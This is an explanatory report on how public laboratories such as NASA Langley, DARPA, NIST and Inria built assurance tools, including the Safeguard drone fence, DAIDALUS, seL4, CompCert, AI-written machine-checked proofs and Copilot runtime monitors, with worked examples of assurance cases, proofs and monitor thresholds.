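# Government research laboratories and the methods of AI assurance

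## What is AI assurance, and which public bodies work on it?

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence and argument that justify confidence in how an AI system will behave. The practice is older than AI, and makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices already have to show that a product's software is safe enough before the product goes into service. DO-178C, the main standard for civil aircraft software, has around 71 separate objectives, according to *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), which describes a project to make such certification cheaper. Public bodies have funded or written many of the tools for this work, and some now want to extend them to AI.

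The older methods are harder to apply to machine learning because nobody writes down the procedure that a trained model follows. Developers show the model many examples and correct its wrong outputs. The result is a set of numbers, billions of them in some language models, with no obvious meaning in terms of the task. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns test teams that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A small change in the input can change the output, so a result from one test is weak evidence about the next case. The guidebook treats hand-programmed AI, such as an expert system, as ordinary software.

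US President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that the government now prefers "super intelligence" in official documents. This report still uses "AI".

### A drone that must stay inside a fence

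Suppose a drone, or unmanned aircraft system (UAS), has to stay over one uninhabited field. Its autopilot is a cheap commercial part, perhaps running open-source code, and nobody has established how often it fails. In one such failure, in August 2010, an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy robot helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, by Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, describes Safeguard, a device for this problem that they and other engineers built at NASA's Langley Research Center in Virginia.

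Safeguard is a second, much simpler system added to the drone without changing the autopilot. It has its own position sensors and steps in when the drone gets too close to the fence. Engineers call this arrangement a simplex architecture. Safeguard contains no AI, and the autopilot need not contain any either, but the same reasoning would apply to a drone flown by a neural network because it does not depend on how the autopilot works.

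Before take-off, the operator loads a polygon with a floor and a ceiling. The polygon's edge is the hard boundary, which the drone must never cross. During the flight, Safeguard keeps recalculating ε, the furthest distance the drone could travel if its motors lost power at that moment. The terminate boundary lies ε inside the hard boundary, so a drone that loses power there should come down before it reaches the edge. A warning boundary lies further in, at a distance that depends on ε multiplied by a factor ρ, greater than 1, that the operator can tune. At the warning boundary, Safeguard signals the pilot or autopilot to turn back. At the terminate boundary, the designers treat control as lost, and Safeguard signals a separate mechanism that can cut the motors or open a parachute. As the drone speeds up, ε grows and both inner boundaries move further from the edge.

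The specification requires the drone to stay inside the polygon, between floor and ceiling. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its stated specification, which here means checking that Safeguard can tell inside from outside and gives its signals in time. *Validation* is checking that the specification is what users and the situation need. If the operator has drawn the polygon around the wrong field, Safeguard could pass every verification check and still hold the drone over a school. Validation also covers what happens at the terminate boundary. Dill and colleagues accept a crash over an empty field, but expect more complex measures near people.

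Shankar and colleagues describe a newer approach to certification, called Overarching Properties, that includes much the same ideas under the names intent and correctness. It also requires that anything the system does beyond its intent be harmless or acceptable. This requirement is modest for a fence monitor, but it may be the hardest one to meet for a large AI model, which has many abilities that nobody specified.

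An *assurance case* is a structured argument linking a safety claim to the evidence for it. Shankar and colleagues give a template for physical machines under software control. Adapted to the drone, it comes out roughly like this:

The drone never crosses the hard boundary if the wind stays within assumed limits, the drone travels no further than ε without power, the position estimate is accurate, the motors stop on command, and the software computes the boundaries correctly.

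This layout lets a sceptical reviewer attack each premise separately. The Langley team put most of its effort into the software premise. *SAFEGUARD*, a progress report on the same system by Young, Dill and colleagues, places much of the remaining work outside that premise. Wind can change the stopping distance, and they wanted tests on a broader range of aircraft to refine their estimate of that distance. They also mention the option of forbidding take-off when the wind exceeds a threshold, which would make the wind premise safer by reducing the set of flights that the claim covers.

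An assurance case can also be wrong. On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all fourteen people aboard died. Fuel had leaked near an exposed hot duct. The aircraft's makers had prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2004, and the official inquiry found that a proper one would have prevented the loss. Shankar and colleagues conclude that engineers should prefer designs with a simple safety argument. For the Nimrod, that argument would have been that fuel and sources of ignition never meet outside the combustion chamber, which anyone inspecting the aircraft could check.

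Some researchers try to quantify confidence in the whole argument. *Lifting Formal Proof to Practice via an Assurance Case* presents an assurance case for another drone fence, a monitor that enforces a height ceiling. The method combines proofs, test evidence and expert judgements by attaching a probability distribution to each assertion, then calculates how likely any claim is to hold in practice. The accuracy of the result depends on the quality of the expert judgements.

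### Proof, testing, monitoring and attack

*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, to cover every case the specification describes. One way Safeguard determines whether a drone is inside a polygon is ray casting, which draws a line outward from the drone's position and counts the polygon edges it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The Langley team wrote its algorithms in PVS, a program that checks each step of a proof, and proved many of the core functions correct, including the one that decides whether the line crosses an edge. Young and colleagues report that the work also revealed awkward shapes that could have caused problems.

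Dill and colleagues acknowledge two gaps in the proofs. They did not prove the complete ray-casting method, which they expected to be about as hard as proving the Jordan curve theorem (a closed curve that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside). The proofs also assume numbers of infinite precision, while a flight computer rounds, so even this most mathematical part of the case relies partly on testing. They tested the code on 500 polygons with 200 points each. Exact agreement between code and specification was impossible, so they checked that any point on which the two disagreed lay very close to an edge.

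A test gives direct evidence about the real machine, but only for the cases it covers. In one flight test, Young and colleagues flew a drone at 8 metres a second, 30 metres up, towards a no-fly zone above a road junction. Safeguard's warning made it back away three times. They then simulated an autopilot that ignored the warning, and the terminate signal made the drone land before it reached the zone. In a separate series of boundary crossings, they found no false alarms and no missed detections.

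Such a record is stronger evidence when it covers more flights. If *n* independent flights pass without a failure, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, so a hundred clean flights are still compatible with a failure rate of 3 per cent. The limit also assumes that future flights resemble the test flights. General-purpose AI models are usually tested with *evaluations*, which are designed tests that measure what a model can do or how it behaves. The assumption that future use will resemble the tests is much less reliable for these models, because users can type anything.

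A *runtime monitor* is a small program that watches a running system and reports when a stated property is violated. Because it checks the flight in progress, it can catch a fault that no one foresaw. Safeguard is a monitor that can also stop the drone. It depends on good sensors and enough time to act. Ordinary drone fences share a processor and sensors with the autopilot, so a single fault can disable both. This is why Safeguard carries its own positioning unit. A monitor also needs a property to check, and it is much harder to specify exactly what a language model must never do than to give the coordinates of a fence.

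A *red team* is a group authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, used red teams in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. They attacked vehicles whose software other teams had rebuilt with formal methods. The threat model in *The HACMS program* gave attackers full knowledge of the system, including its source code, but no physical access. Fisher reported in *Formal Methods at Scale* that in the later tests the red team could not disrupt the rebuilt vehicles, even when it could run its own code with full administrator rights in one isolated part of the computer.

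A successful attack shows that a weakness exists, but a failed one is weaker evidence that the system is secure, since a better team or another month might have succeeded. The HACMS result is stronger than most because the attackers had so much access, though the programme excluded physical attacks and assumed that the hardware was correct. A red team testing the fenced drone would probably attack the GPS signal or the file that holds the polygon rather than the geometry.

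### Who does the work

The public bodies in this field differ most in whom they employ. In-house laboratories, such as NASA's Langley and Ames research centres and the Air Force Research Laboratory, have their own researchers, typically civil servants working alongside contractors. Langley's Safety-Critical Avionics Systems branch runs a long-standing formal methods programme, and the Safeguard engineers came from the same branch. According to NASA, the programme's products include verified software for computing with polygons, algorithms that help drones avoid other aircraft, and an editor for PVS.

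The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, is a measurement institute with its own laboratories. It mainly produces measurement methods and guidelines that others can adopt. Under the division of labour NIST (2026) set out in March, its Information Technology Laboratory studies how to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy, while a separate centre tests the most advanced models.

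Funding agencies such as DARPA pay outside teams to do research and have no laboratories of their own. Their staff choose a problem, select the teams and manage the programme for a few years. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does this for the US intelligence agencies, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) works in a similar way. A NIST evaluation programme with the same initials, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, is unrelated to the British agency.

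Some laboratories work for the government without being part of it. The American version is the federally funded research and development centre, which a university, nonprofit or company runs under a long-term agreement with a sponsoring agency. Carnegie Mellon University runs one for the Department of Defense, the Software Engineering Institute, with roughly 700 staff and about $130 million a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has the same legal form, while the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is a university-affiliated research centre, which is slightly different. These laboratories have a clear main advantage in being able to hire outside the federal rules on recruitment and pay, though the federation has reason to stress the advantages because it wants a new centre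 of this kind for AI.

AI safety institutes are the newest type. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has over 100 technical staff and calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its American counterpart is the testing centre at NIST, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page of the same name, the centre's remit includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated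 Press story published by ABC News.

These types overlap. CAISSI is a safety institute inside a measurement institute. Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds Mars rovers for NASA, so a tool credited to NASA may be the work of university employees.

### Who gets the credit

Tools described as "from DARPA" are almost always built by other organisations. DARPA funded DesCert, for example, through a programme to speed up software certification, but SRI International (a nonprofit research institute), Honeywell and the University of Washington built it. Fisher notes that the mission computers on the HACMS vehicles ran seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof behind it, developed by Data61, which is part of Australia's national science agency. An Australian public laboratory therefore shares the credit for HACMS, DARPA's best-known result in the field.

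The label is more accurate for Safeguard, since NASA employees designed the system and did the proofs, although the proof checker they used, PVS, came from SRI.

The rest of this report identifies who funded each tool, who built it and who maintains it. The funder usually chose the problem. The builders have the expertise and often keep it after the contract ends. The maintainer, who may be neither the funder nor the builder, matters most to anyone who wants to use the tool today.

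## Which proof tools came out of public laboratories?

Aviation engineers took up proof because testing could not confirm the low failure rates they needed. Butler, Carreño and colleagues (2002) calculated in *NASA Langley’s Research and Technology-Transfer Program in Formal Methods* that engineers would have to run a system for more than a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, to show by testing alone that it fails less than once in a billion hours. Some engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the versions' outputs, but experiments had found that the teams' mistakes were not independent, as this method requires them to be.

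### PVS and who paid for it

An interactive theorem prover is a program for writing proofs that a computer can check. The user describes a system in a mathematical language, states a property to prove, and gives commands such as "replace this name with its definition" or "split this into two cases". The prover carries out a command only if a rule of logic allows it, then shows what is left to prove. The proof is finished when nothing is left. A poorly chosen command wastes time, but it cannot produce a false theorem unless the prover has a bug. The variables stand for any number, not for sample values, so the result holds for every input within the assumptions.

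The nonprofit SRI International built PVS (Prototype Verification System) in the early 1990s, initially with its own money, according to its manuals. NASA, DARPA, the Naval Research Laboratory, the National Science Foundation and the Air Force's research office then paid for part of the later work. NASA's Langley centre, a public laboratory, kept PVS going, largely by being a demanding user. Butler and colleagues list Langley's in-house contributions to PVS, a contract to open it up and classes to teach it. Langley still publishes a library of mathematics already proved in PVS.

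### What "well clear" means

US flight rules require pilots to stay "well clear" of other aircraft but give no distance. Pilots on board judge it by eye, but a drone's software needs numbers, which a research panel that included NASA set out to choose. To help drones stay well clear, NASA's Langley Research Center developed DAIDALUS (Detect and Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems), which warns a drone's remote pilot of nearby aircraft and shows which turns, climbs and speeds to avoid.

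Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, in *DAIDALUS*, give the definition. Let **s** be the horizontal position of one aircraft relative to the other, **v** its relative velocity, and s_z the difference in height. With the default settings, the two aircraft have lost well clear when both of these conditions hold:

- horizontal: ‖**s**‖ ≤ D, or else d ≤ D and 0 ≤ τ ≤ T
- vertical: |s_z| ≤ H

Here d is the distance at which the aircraft would pass if neither turned. D is 4,000 feet, H is 450 feet and T is 35 seconds. The quantity τ roughly measures the time left, and for aircraft that are getting closer it equals (D² − ‖**s**‖²) / (**s**·**v**).

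Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly straight at each other, closing at 500 feet a second (about 300 knots). They are still well clear at 20,000 feet apart, when τ is 38.4 seconds, but no longer well clear at 18,000 feet, when τ is 34.2 seconds.

Langley's mathematicians stated in PVS four properties that any sensible definition of well clear should have, and proved them for several variants of the definition the panel eventually chose. *Formal Methods in the Field Air* (Dutle 2024) lists the properties. In the table, W(t) means that two aircraft flying straight have lost well clear at time t.

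| Property | In symbols | Effect on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | W gives the same answer for (**s**, **v**) and (−**s**, −**v**), with the vertical terms reversed too | Both aircraft agree on whether there is a problem |
| Local convexity | If W(t₁) and W(t₃), and t₁ < t₂ < t₃, then W(t₂) | An alert does not vanish and return |
| Extensibility | If every threshold in set P is no larger than in set Q, W under P implies W under Q | Severity rises monotonically, because the severe zone lies inside the mild one |
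| Convergence | If W holds at any time, it holds at the closest approach | An alert does not stop before the most dangerous moment |

Symmetry is easy to prove. Swapping the two aircraft turns **s** into −**s** and **v** into −**v**. The person tells PVS to expand the definition on both sides. Since −**s** has the same length as **s**, and (−**s**)·(−**v**) equals **s**·**v**, d and τ do not change. The size of the height difference does not change either, which completes the proof.

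Local convexity takes more work. After t seconds of straight flight the relative position is **s** + t**v**. Putting that into the condition τ ≤ T and rearranging gives

v²t² + (2**s**·**v** + Tv²)t + (s² + T**s**·**v** − D²) ≤ 0.

The left side is a parabola that opens upwards, so it can be at or below zero for only one unbroken stretch of time. The rest of the proof joins that stretch to the one when the aircraft are within D of each other, then keeps only the part of the result that overlaps the single stretch when their heights are close.

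These proofs affected the rule itself. At first the panel had considered experiments, pilots' experience and other subjective measures. According to *Detect & Avoid Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems* (Muñoz, 2015), the panel came to require symmetry, local convexity and a well-clear zone larger than the zone used by TCAS, the collision-avoidance system already on airliners. These requirements helped it discard two of the three proposed definitions. The larger zone was meant to give the drone's pilot a milder warning before TCAS issues a command to manoeuvre.

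The Langley team also proved that the DAIDALUS algorithms respect the definition. Dutle gives three of the results:

- The software's predicted interval contains a time t if and only if the projected aircraft would lose well clear at t.
- A manoeuvre that the software marks as free of conflict has no conflict within the look-ahead time.
- The software issues an alert if and only if its guidance says to leave the current path.

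The "if and only if" rules out false alarms as well as missed ones. But the results apply to projections in which the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed. If it turns, the software has to start again from the new positions. The original proofs also assumed the position data were accurate. In *Sensor Uncertainty Mitigation and Dynamic Well Clear Volumes in DAIDALUS*, Narkawicz, Muñoz and Dutle describe a later addition to handle sensor error.

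### From the proof to the code

As with Safeguard, the proofs for DAIDALUS assume exact arithmetic, but the code rounds. The Langley team connects the PVS model to the Java and C++ code with a method it calls MINERVA (Mirrored Implementation Numerically Evaluated against Rigorously Verified Algorithms). Programmers write the code to mirror the model closely, then run the model and the code on the same test cases and compare the answers.

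Muñoz and colleagues report an early version of this comparison. They used 95 difficult encounters, each about 180 time steps long, that NASA had designed with the Air Force and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The two versions' yes-or-no outputs had to match. For each range of unsafe manoeuvres, they picked 400 random points and counted the versions as different if more than 1 per cent disagreed. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of the roughly 17,000 steps failed, which is at most 17.

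That is good agreement, but the theorem covers every encounter, while the evidence linking it to the aircraft comes from tests of 95. Langley has since built tools to narrow this gap. PRECiSA calculates how large a program's rounding error can get and flags any "if" statement where rounding could make the program take the wrong branch. ReFlow converts a formula in exact numbers into C code and produces a PVS-checkable certificate about the rounding error.

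DAIDALUS is in use. NASA publishes the code under its own open-source licence, and the US standard for detect-and-avoid systems, DO-365, includes it in an appendix as the reference implementation. According to Dutle, a Navy system called Guardian also contains it.

A related project found an error in the published standard for broadcasting aircraft positions. Aircraft send their positions in a compressed format with only 35 bits for the location, so each message fits about 1,800 places on the globe and the receiver has to work out which is right. Pilots and manufacturers had complained of inaccurate positions, and an official at the Federal Aviation Administration suggested that Langley look into it. The PVS model showed that a receiver that followed the standard exactly could place an aircraft hundreds of miles from where it was, an error that checking code against the standard would not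 have found.

### A helicopter under attack

The seL4 operating-system kernel came from NICTA, a research laboratory that Australia's federal and state governments funded. A kernel is the core program that decides which memory and devices other programs may use, so an attacker who controls it can bypass most protections elsewhere in the computer. Data61 absorbed NICTA in 2015 and gave up the seL4 team in 2021.

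In 2009 the NICTA team finished a proof that seL4's C code can do only what its specification allows. This rules out whole classes of bugs, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. The team used Isabelle, a prover from the universities of Cambridge and Munich. The proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025).

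The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were all correct. Later proofs extended the result to the compiled program on some processors and showed that seL4 isolates programs from one another. They still do not cover timing, so a program might obtain secret data by measuring how long an operation takes.

DARPA's HACMS programme put seL4 on the mission computer of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The engineers moved the old, untrusted camera software into a sealed compartment running Linux and relied on seL4 to keep it there, rather than proving all the software on board correct. The red team attacked from inside this compartment.

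In the last test, in February 2017, the helicopter flew a route in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2018), who worked on seL4, describe the test in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick that someone had plugged in during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks took over some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the helicopter, and the pilot never touched the controls.

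The flight showed that a proof about a small kernel can protect a large machine full of unproved software, which takes much less work than proving everything. A single flight cannot establish a failure rate.

### Rocq and CompCert

France has the longest-running public effort. Researchers at Inria, the national institute for computer science, began work in 1984 on the prover Rocq, known as Coq until 2025. Inria's Xavier Leroy used it to build CompCert, a C compiler (a program that translates C source code into machine instructions). CompCert comes with a proof that if it produces a program, and the source code has no undefined behaviour, then the program does only what the source code allows. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort at about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq.

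CompCert has had an unusually good independent test. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah fed random programs to a range of compilers. Every compiler produced wrong code at some point, including CompCert, but about six years of processor time turned up no errors in the parts of CompCert that its proof covered.

### What this does for AI

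None of these proofs is about a trained model. Suppose a neural network had replaced the camera software on the helicopter. seL4 would have stopped it from overwriting the flight controls, however strangely it behaved. If the network failed to see a power line, though, the kernel would have passed on the mistake perfectly. (Proofs about networks themselves need other tools, which a later section covers.)

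Containment may still be very valuable as AI systems take more actions that no person can follow. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification of the infrastructure that trains and runs models. It acknowledges that proof cannot remove every risk, but argues that proof can eliminate entire classes of vulnerability instead of leaving flaws to be patched one at a time. Expense had always been the obstacle to formal verification.

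### When a language model writes the proof

Writing machine-checked proofs now takes far less work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported machine-checked proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's language model, Claude, wrote the proofs in a project with the company Theorem. They total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

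The team started with fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of random inputs and watch for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already had such tests for these libraries. The team turned each test into a theorem that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program ends normally, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says that the work took a few weeks and that Claude patched bugs it found along the way. It adds that the proofs apply to single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

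The figures of "a few weeks" and seL4's 20 person-years are not directly comparable, because the theorems are very different. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, whereas Anthropic's proofs show only that a program does not crash, so a library that always returned the wrong answer could pass.

A fairer comparison is with another kernel, xv6, a small Unix-like system from MIT. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified it in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, with Claude writing the proofs. Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's report. One of their theorems is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a list of errors.

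| | seL4 (2009) | xv6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Code verified | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | 1.6 million lines |
| Effort | 20 person-years | 102 days, with AI agents |
| Start-up code, assembly and compiler | Assumed correct | Covered by the proof |

The xv6 proof is about ten times as long per line of code, partly because it works at the level of machine instructions. Its length hardly matters now, since nobody has to read it. The proof also revealed 11 bugs in xv6. It does not show that the system will ever respond, or that one program cannot spy on another, which the seL4 team later proved in part for seL4. Kaashoek and Zeldovich still designed the overall plan and the intermediate specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

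Older human proofs can also make the work easier. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou had Claude prove one stage of a compiler correct and wrote none of the proof herself. She gave Claude a template, an earlier proof of a closely related stage, which had taken experts several months.

Much of this work has historically depended on public money. Anthropic's library proofs and the xv6 proof relied on Rocq to reject bad steps. Without a trusted checker, no one could rely on a million-line proof written by AI. The xv6 proof also used a mathematical model of the RISC-V processor written in Sail, a language that researchers at Cambridge and SRI developed with British and DARPA funding.

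But dependence on any particular public tool is getting weaker. Rocq's main rival is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft after several years at SRI. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude used Lean to write a proof of 13 million lines in 11 days. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have moved their entire xv6 proof from Rocq to Lean. The work of translating a proof that size would once have been a serious reason to keep using Rocq. If Inria stopped developing Rocq, AI systems could probably continue writing proofs with little delay.

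AI has not made it easy to know what to prove. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected the difficulty to move from the proof to the specification, and Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, say that it has. Their employer sells verification services, which gives them an interest in saying so, but the xv6 project supports their claim. The project found a bug in the Sail model of the processor, and a proof based on a wrong model can pass every check and still be wrong about the machine.

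Langley's best work was of this kind. Claude could probably now produce the DAIDALUS proofs in an afternoon, but someone would still have to sit on the panel, work out that an alert should never vanish and return, and persuade the other members to drop two definitions that did not meet that requirement.

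## How do runtime monitors let untrusted software fly?

An aircraft can fly with software that nobody has proved correct, as long as something simpler can take over in time. Engineers call this run-time assurance, and the Safeguard drone fence provides it for a commercial autopilot. According to *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022), the monitor must be independent of the system it watches, simpler than that system, and less likely to fail. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) report growing interest in run-time assurance for aircraft systems that engineers cannot adequately assure at the design stage. A trained neural network is an obvious example of such a system.

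### A simple controller behind a clever one

The standard design is the Simplex architecture, which came from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) considered factories as well as weapons. They describe a plant whose researchers had found that a small change to the control software would improve the product. The line manager refused to allow it because the last change to that software had stopped the whole process. Running several copies and taking a majority vote would not have helped. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the others outvote the upgrade, and if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

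Simplex has three parts. An advanced controller, which engineers don't have to trust, runs the machine in normal conditions. A simple backup controller, which they do trust, can keep the machine safe, though it may perform less well. A switch monitors the machine and hands control to the backup before recovery becomes impossible.

In Sha (2008), *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, the switch rejects any command that might make the machine unstable and accepts all others. It doesn't have to judge whether the advanced controller's commands are correct, which is often impossible. The advanced part can therefore be anything, including a person. One of Sha's examples is a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves morphine. The pump has to be safe whatever the patient does, because nobody can verify the patient.

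The Boeing 777 uses the same principle. Its normal controller is new and complex, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The secondary controller counts as simple because engineers understand it well. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex with a computer balancing an upside-down pendulum. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and add any bugs they liked. They report that the changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse. This depends on keeping the bugs out of the backup and the switch, and on running the backup on time. The isolation that seL4 gave the Little Bird helicopter is one way to protect these trusted parts.

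### When to hand over

Suppose a drone is flying towards a wall at 20 m/s. The backup controller can brake at 4 m/s², and braking starts half a second after the switch triggers. The drone covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 m while braking, so the switch must trigger before the wall is 60 m away. At 40 m/s the distance would be 220 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

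But the 60 m figure assumes that the advanced controller holds its speed during the delay, and Simplex is designed so that no one has to trust that controller. If a fault made the drone accelerate at 4 m/s² for that half-second, it would need 71 m. If the monitor checks five times a second, as Safeguard does, the drone may keep accelerating for another fifth of a second before the monitor detects the problem, which brings the distance to 80 m.

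With a larger margin, the switch will interrupt more flights that would have ended safely, and operators may turn off a monitor that does this often.

### Writing a monitor in Copilot

Copilot is a NASA language for writing runtime monitors, unrelated to the AI assistants of the same name. The software company Galois and the National Institute of Aerospace began developing it under a NASA contract awarded in 2008. Perez, Dedden and Goodloe explain in *Copilot 3* (2020) that a monitor for an aircraft must not alter what the existing software does, interfere with its timing or force its makers to recertify it.

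A Copilot specification consists of streams. A stream is a sequence of values over time, with one value for each step. A monitor for the drone and the wall could look like this:

```
distance :: Stream Float
distance = extern "distance" Nothing

close :: Stream Bool
close = distance < 90.0

spec = trigger "brake" (close && ([False] ++ close)) [arg distance]
```

The first definition takes the distance to the wall from the drone's other software. The second is true at each step where the distance is below 90 m. In the last line, `[False] ++ close` is `close` delayed by one step, with "false" as its first value. The monitor therefore calls `brake` only when two readings in a row are too low, so one bad reading from the sensor cannot stop the drone. Waiting for the second reading takes another fifth of a second. The same worst-case sum then gives about 89 m, so the threshold is 90 m.

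Here is the monitor over five steps, with the drone at a steady 20 m/s and one false reading:

| Step | Reading (m) | Below 90? | Below 90 one step earlier? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | No | No (starting value) | None |
| 1 | 12 (false) | Yes | No | None |
| 2 | 92 | No | Yes | None |
| 3 | 88 | Yes | No | None |
| 4 | 84 | Yes | Yes | Calls `brake` |

The drone then needs 60 m to stop, so it comes to rest 24 m from the wall.

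Copilot translates the specification into C. This monitor's C program must store one past value, and a monitor that averaged five readings would have to store five. Copilot calculates in advance how many values a monitor must store, and rejects specifications that would need unlimited history. The generated code contains no loops and never allocates more memory, so its running time is predictable too.

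In flight, the drone's main program reads the sensor, copies the reading into a variable called `distance` and calls a function called `step`. That function checks the condition, calls `brake` if the condition is true, and stores the new value for the next check. This method, called sampling, leaves the monitored software almost unchanged, but the monitor misses anything that happens between samples. Copilot supplies the switch in the Simplex design, but engineers have to write the backup, `brake`, themselves.

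### From an English sentence to a monitor

Few flight engineers write requirements as streams. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them use restricted English, and another NASA tool, Ogma, turns the result into a Copilot monitor. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, follow one requirement through the process. An aircraft that drops below 100 m/s must get back to that speed within ten seconds, to avoid a stall. In FRET it has these parts:

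| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | in flight mode |
| Condition | if airspeed < 100 |
| Component | the aircraft shall |
| Timing | within 10 seconds |
| Response | satisfy (airspeed >= 100) |

Even this sentence is ambiguous. The ten seconds could start when the speed first drops below 100, or restart at every moment it stays there, which would keep moving the deadline. FRET uses the first meaning and shows the engineer a diagram of it. It then writes the requirement in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. The formula refers only to the past, so a monitor can evaluate it immediately. The formula for this one requirement is several lines long, and few people could write it by hand without a mistake.

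The engineer also has to define the terms, for example that "flight" means an altitude above zero. Ogma then produces the Copilot specification. It can also generate code that connects the monitor to NASA's core Flight System, which many of the agency's spacecraft use, or to the Robot Operating System.

Perez, Mavridou and their co-authors tested the monitor by stalling an aircraft in a flight simulator. The alarm came on after ten seconds below the limit, as intended, but stayed on after the aircraft recovered. The formula requires the rule to have held at every moment so far, so one violation makes it false for good, even after landing. An engineer who wants the alarm to clear after recovery would need a different requirement.

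They also attached monitors to two control programs from a set of Lockheed Martin test problems and fed in random data. Some monitors went off within seconds, including in cases where model checkers, which try to search every possible state of a system, had run out of time.

NASA has also used R2U2, a monitoring tool from Kristin Rozier's group at Iowa State University. It once ran in spare space on a chip that controlled the knee of Robonaut2, a NASA humanoid robot. Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier report in *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification* that NASA's Lunar Gateway project surveyed the available tools and chose R2U2 for the software that manages the planned space station. One example rule is that whenever a shared resource is active, exactly one task is using it.

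### Checking the monitor

A faulty monitor can miss an emergency or interrupt a healthy flight. Scott, Dodds and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Experience Report)*, describe CopilotVerifier, which runs each time Copilot generates a C program and tries to prove that the program matches its specification. They did not try to prove that Copilot translates every possible specification correctly, which is the kind of proof Leroy pursued for C programs with CompCert. The project took just under a year.

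The method, bisimulation, treats the specification and the C program as two machines that advance together. The verifier proves that they start in matching states. It then proves that whenever their states match, both machines make the same calls to functions such as `brake` in the next step and end it in matching states. They therefore match at every step, however long the flight lasts. For the braking monitor, the states match when the value stored in the C program equals the previous value of `close`.

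An automated solver does the proofs. For a thermostat that averages five readings, it has to prove 44 statements about a single step. Ten are about whether the stored values agree, thirty about whether the program stays within the bounds of its array, and four about whether both versions call the same functions with the same values.

The verifier found several bugs in Copilot, all since fixed. Some made the C program access memory it shouldn't have, and one of these went unnoticed until 2022. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler one in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*. Copilot's function for the sign of a number should return 0 for zero, but the C version returned 1. A monitor with that bug could work for years until a reading was exactly zero. The researchers also used the verifier on a Copilot version of NASA's "well clear"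 rule for drones and on safety monitors from experimental flights.

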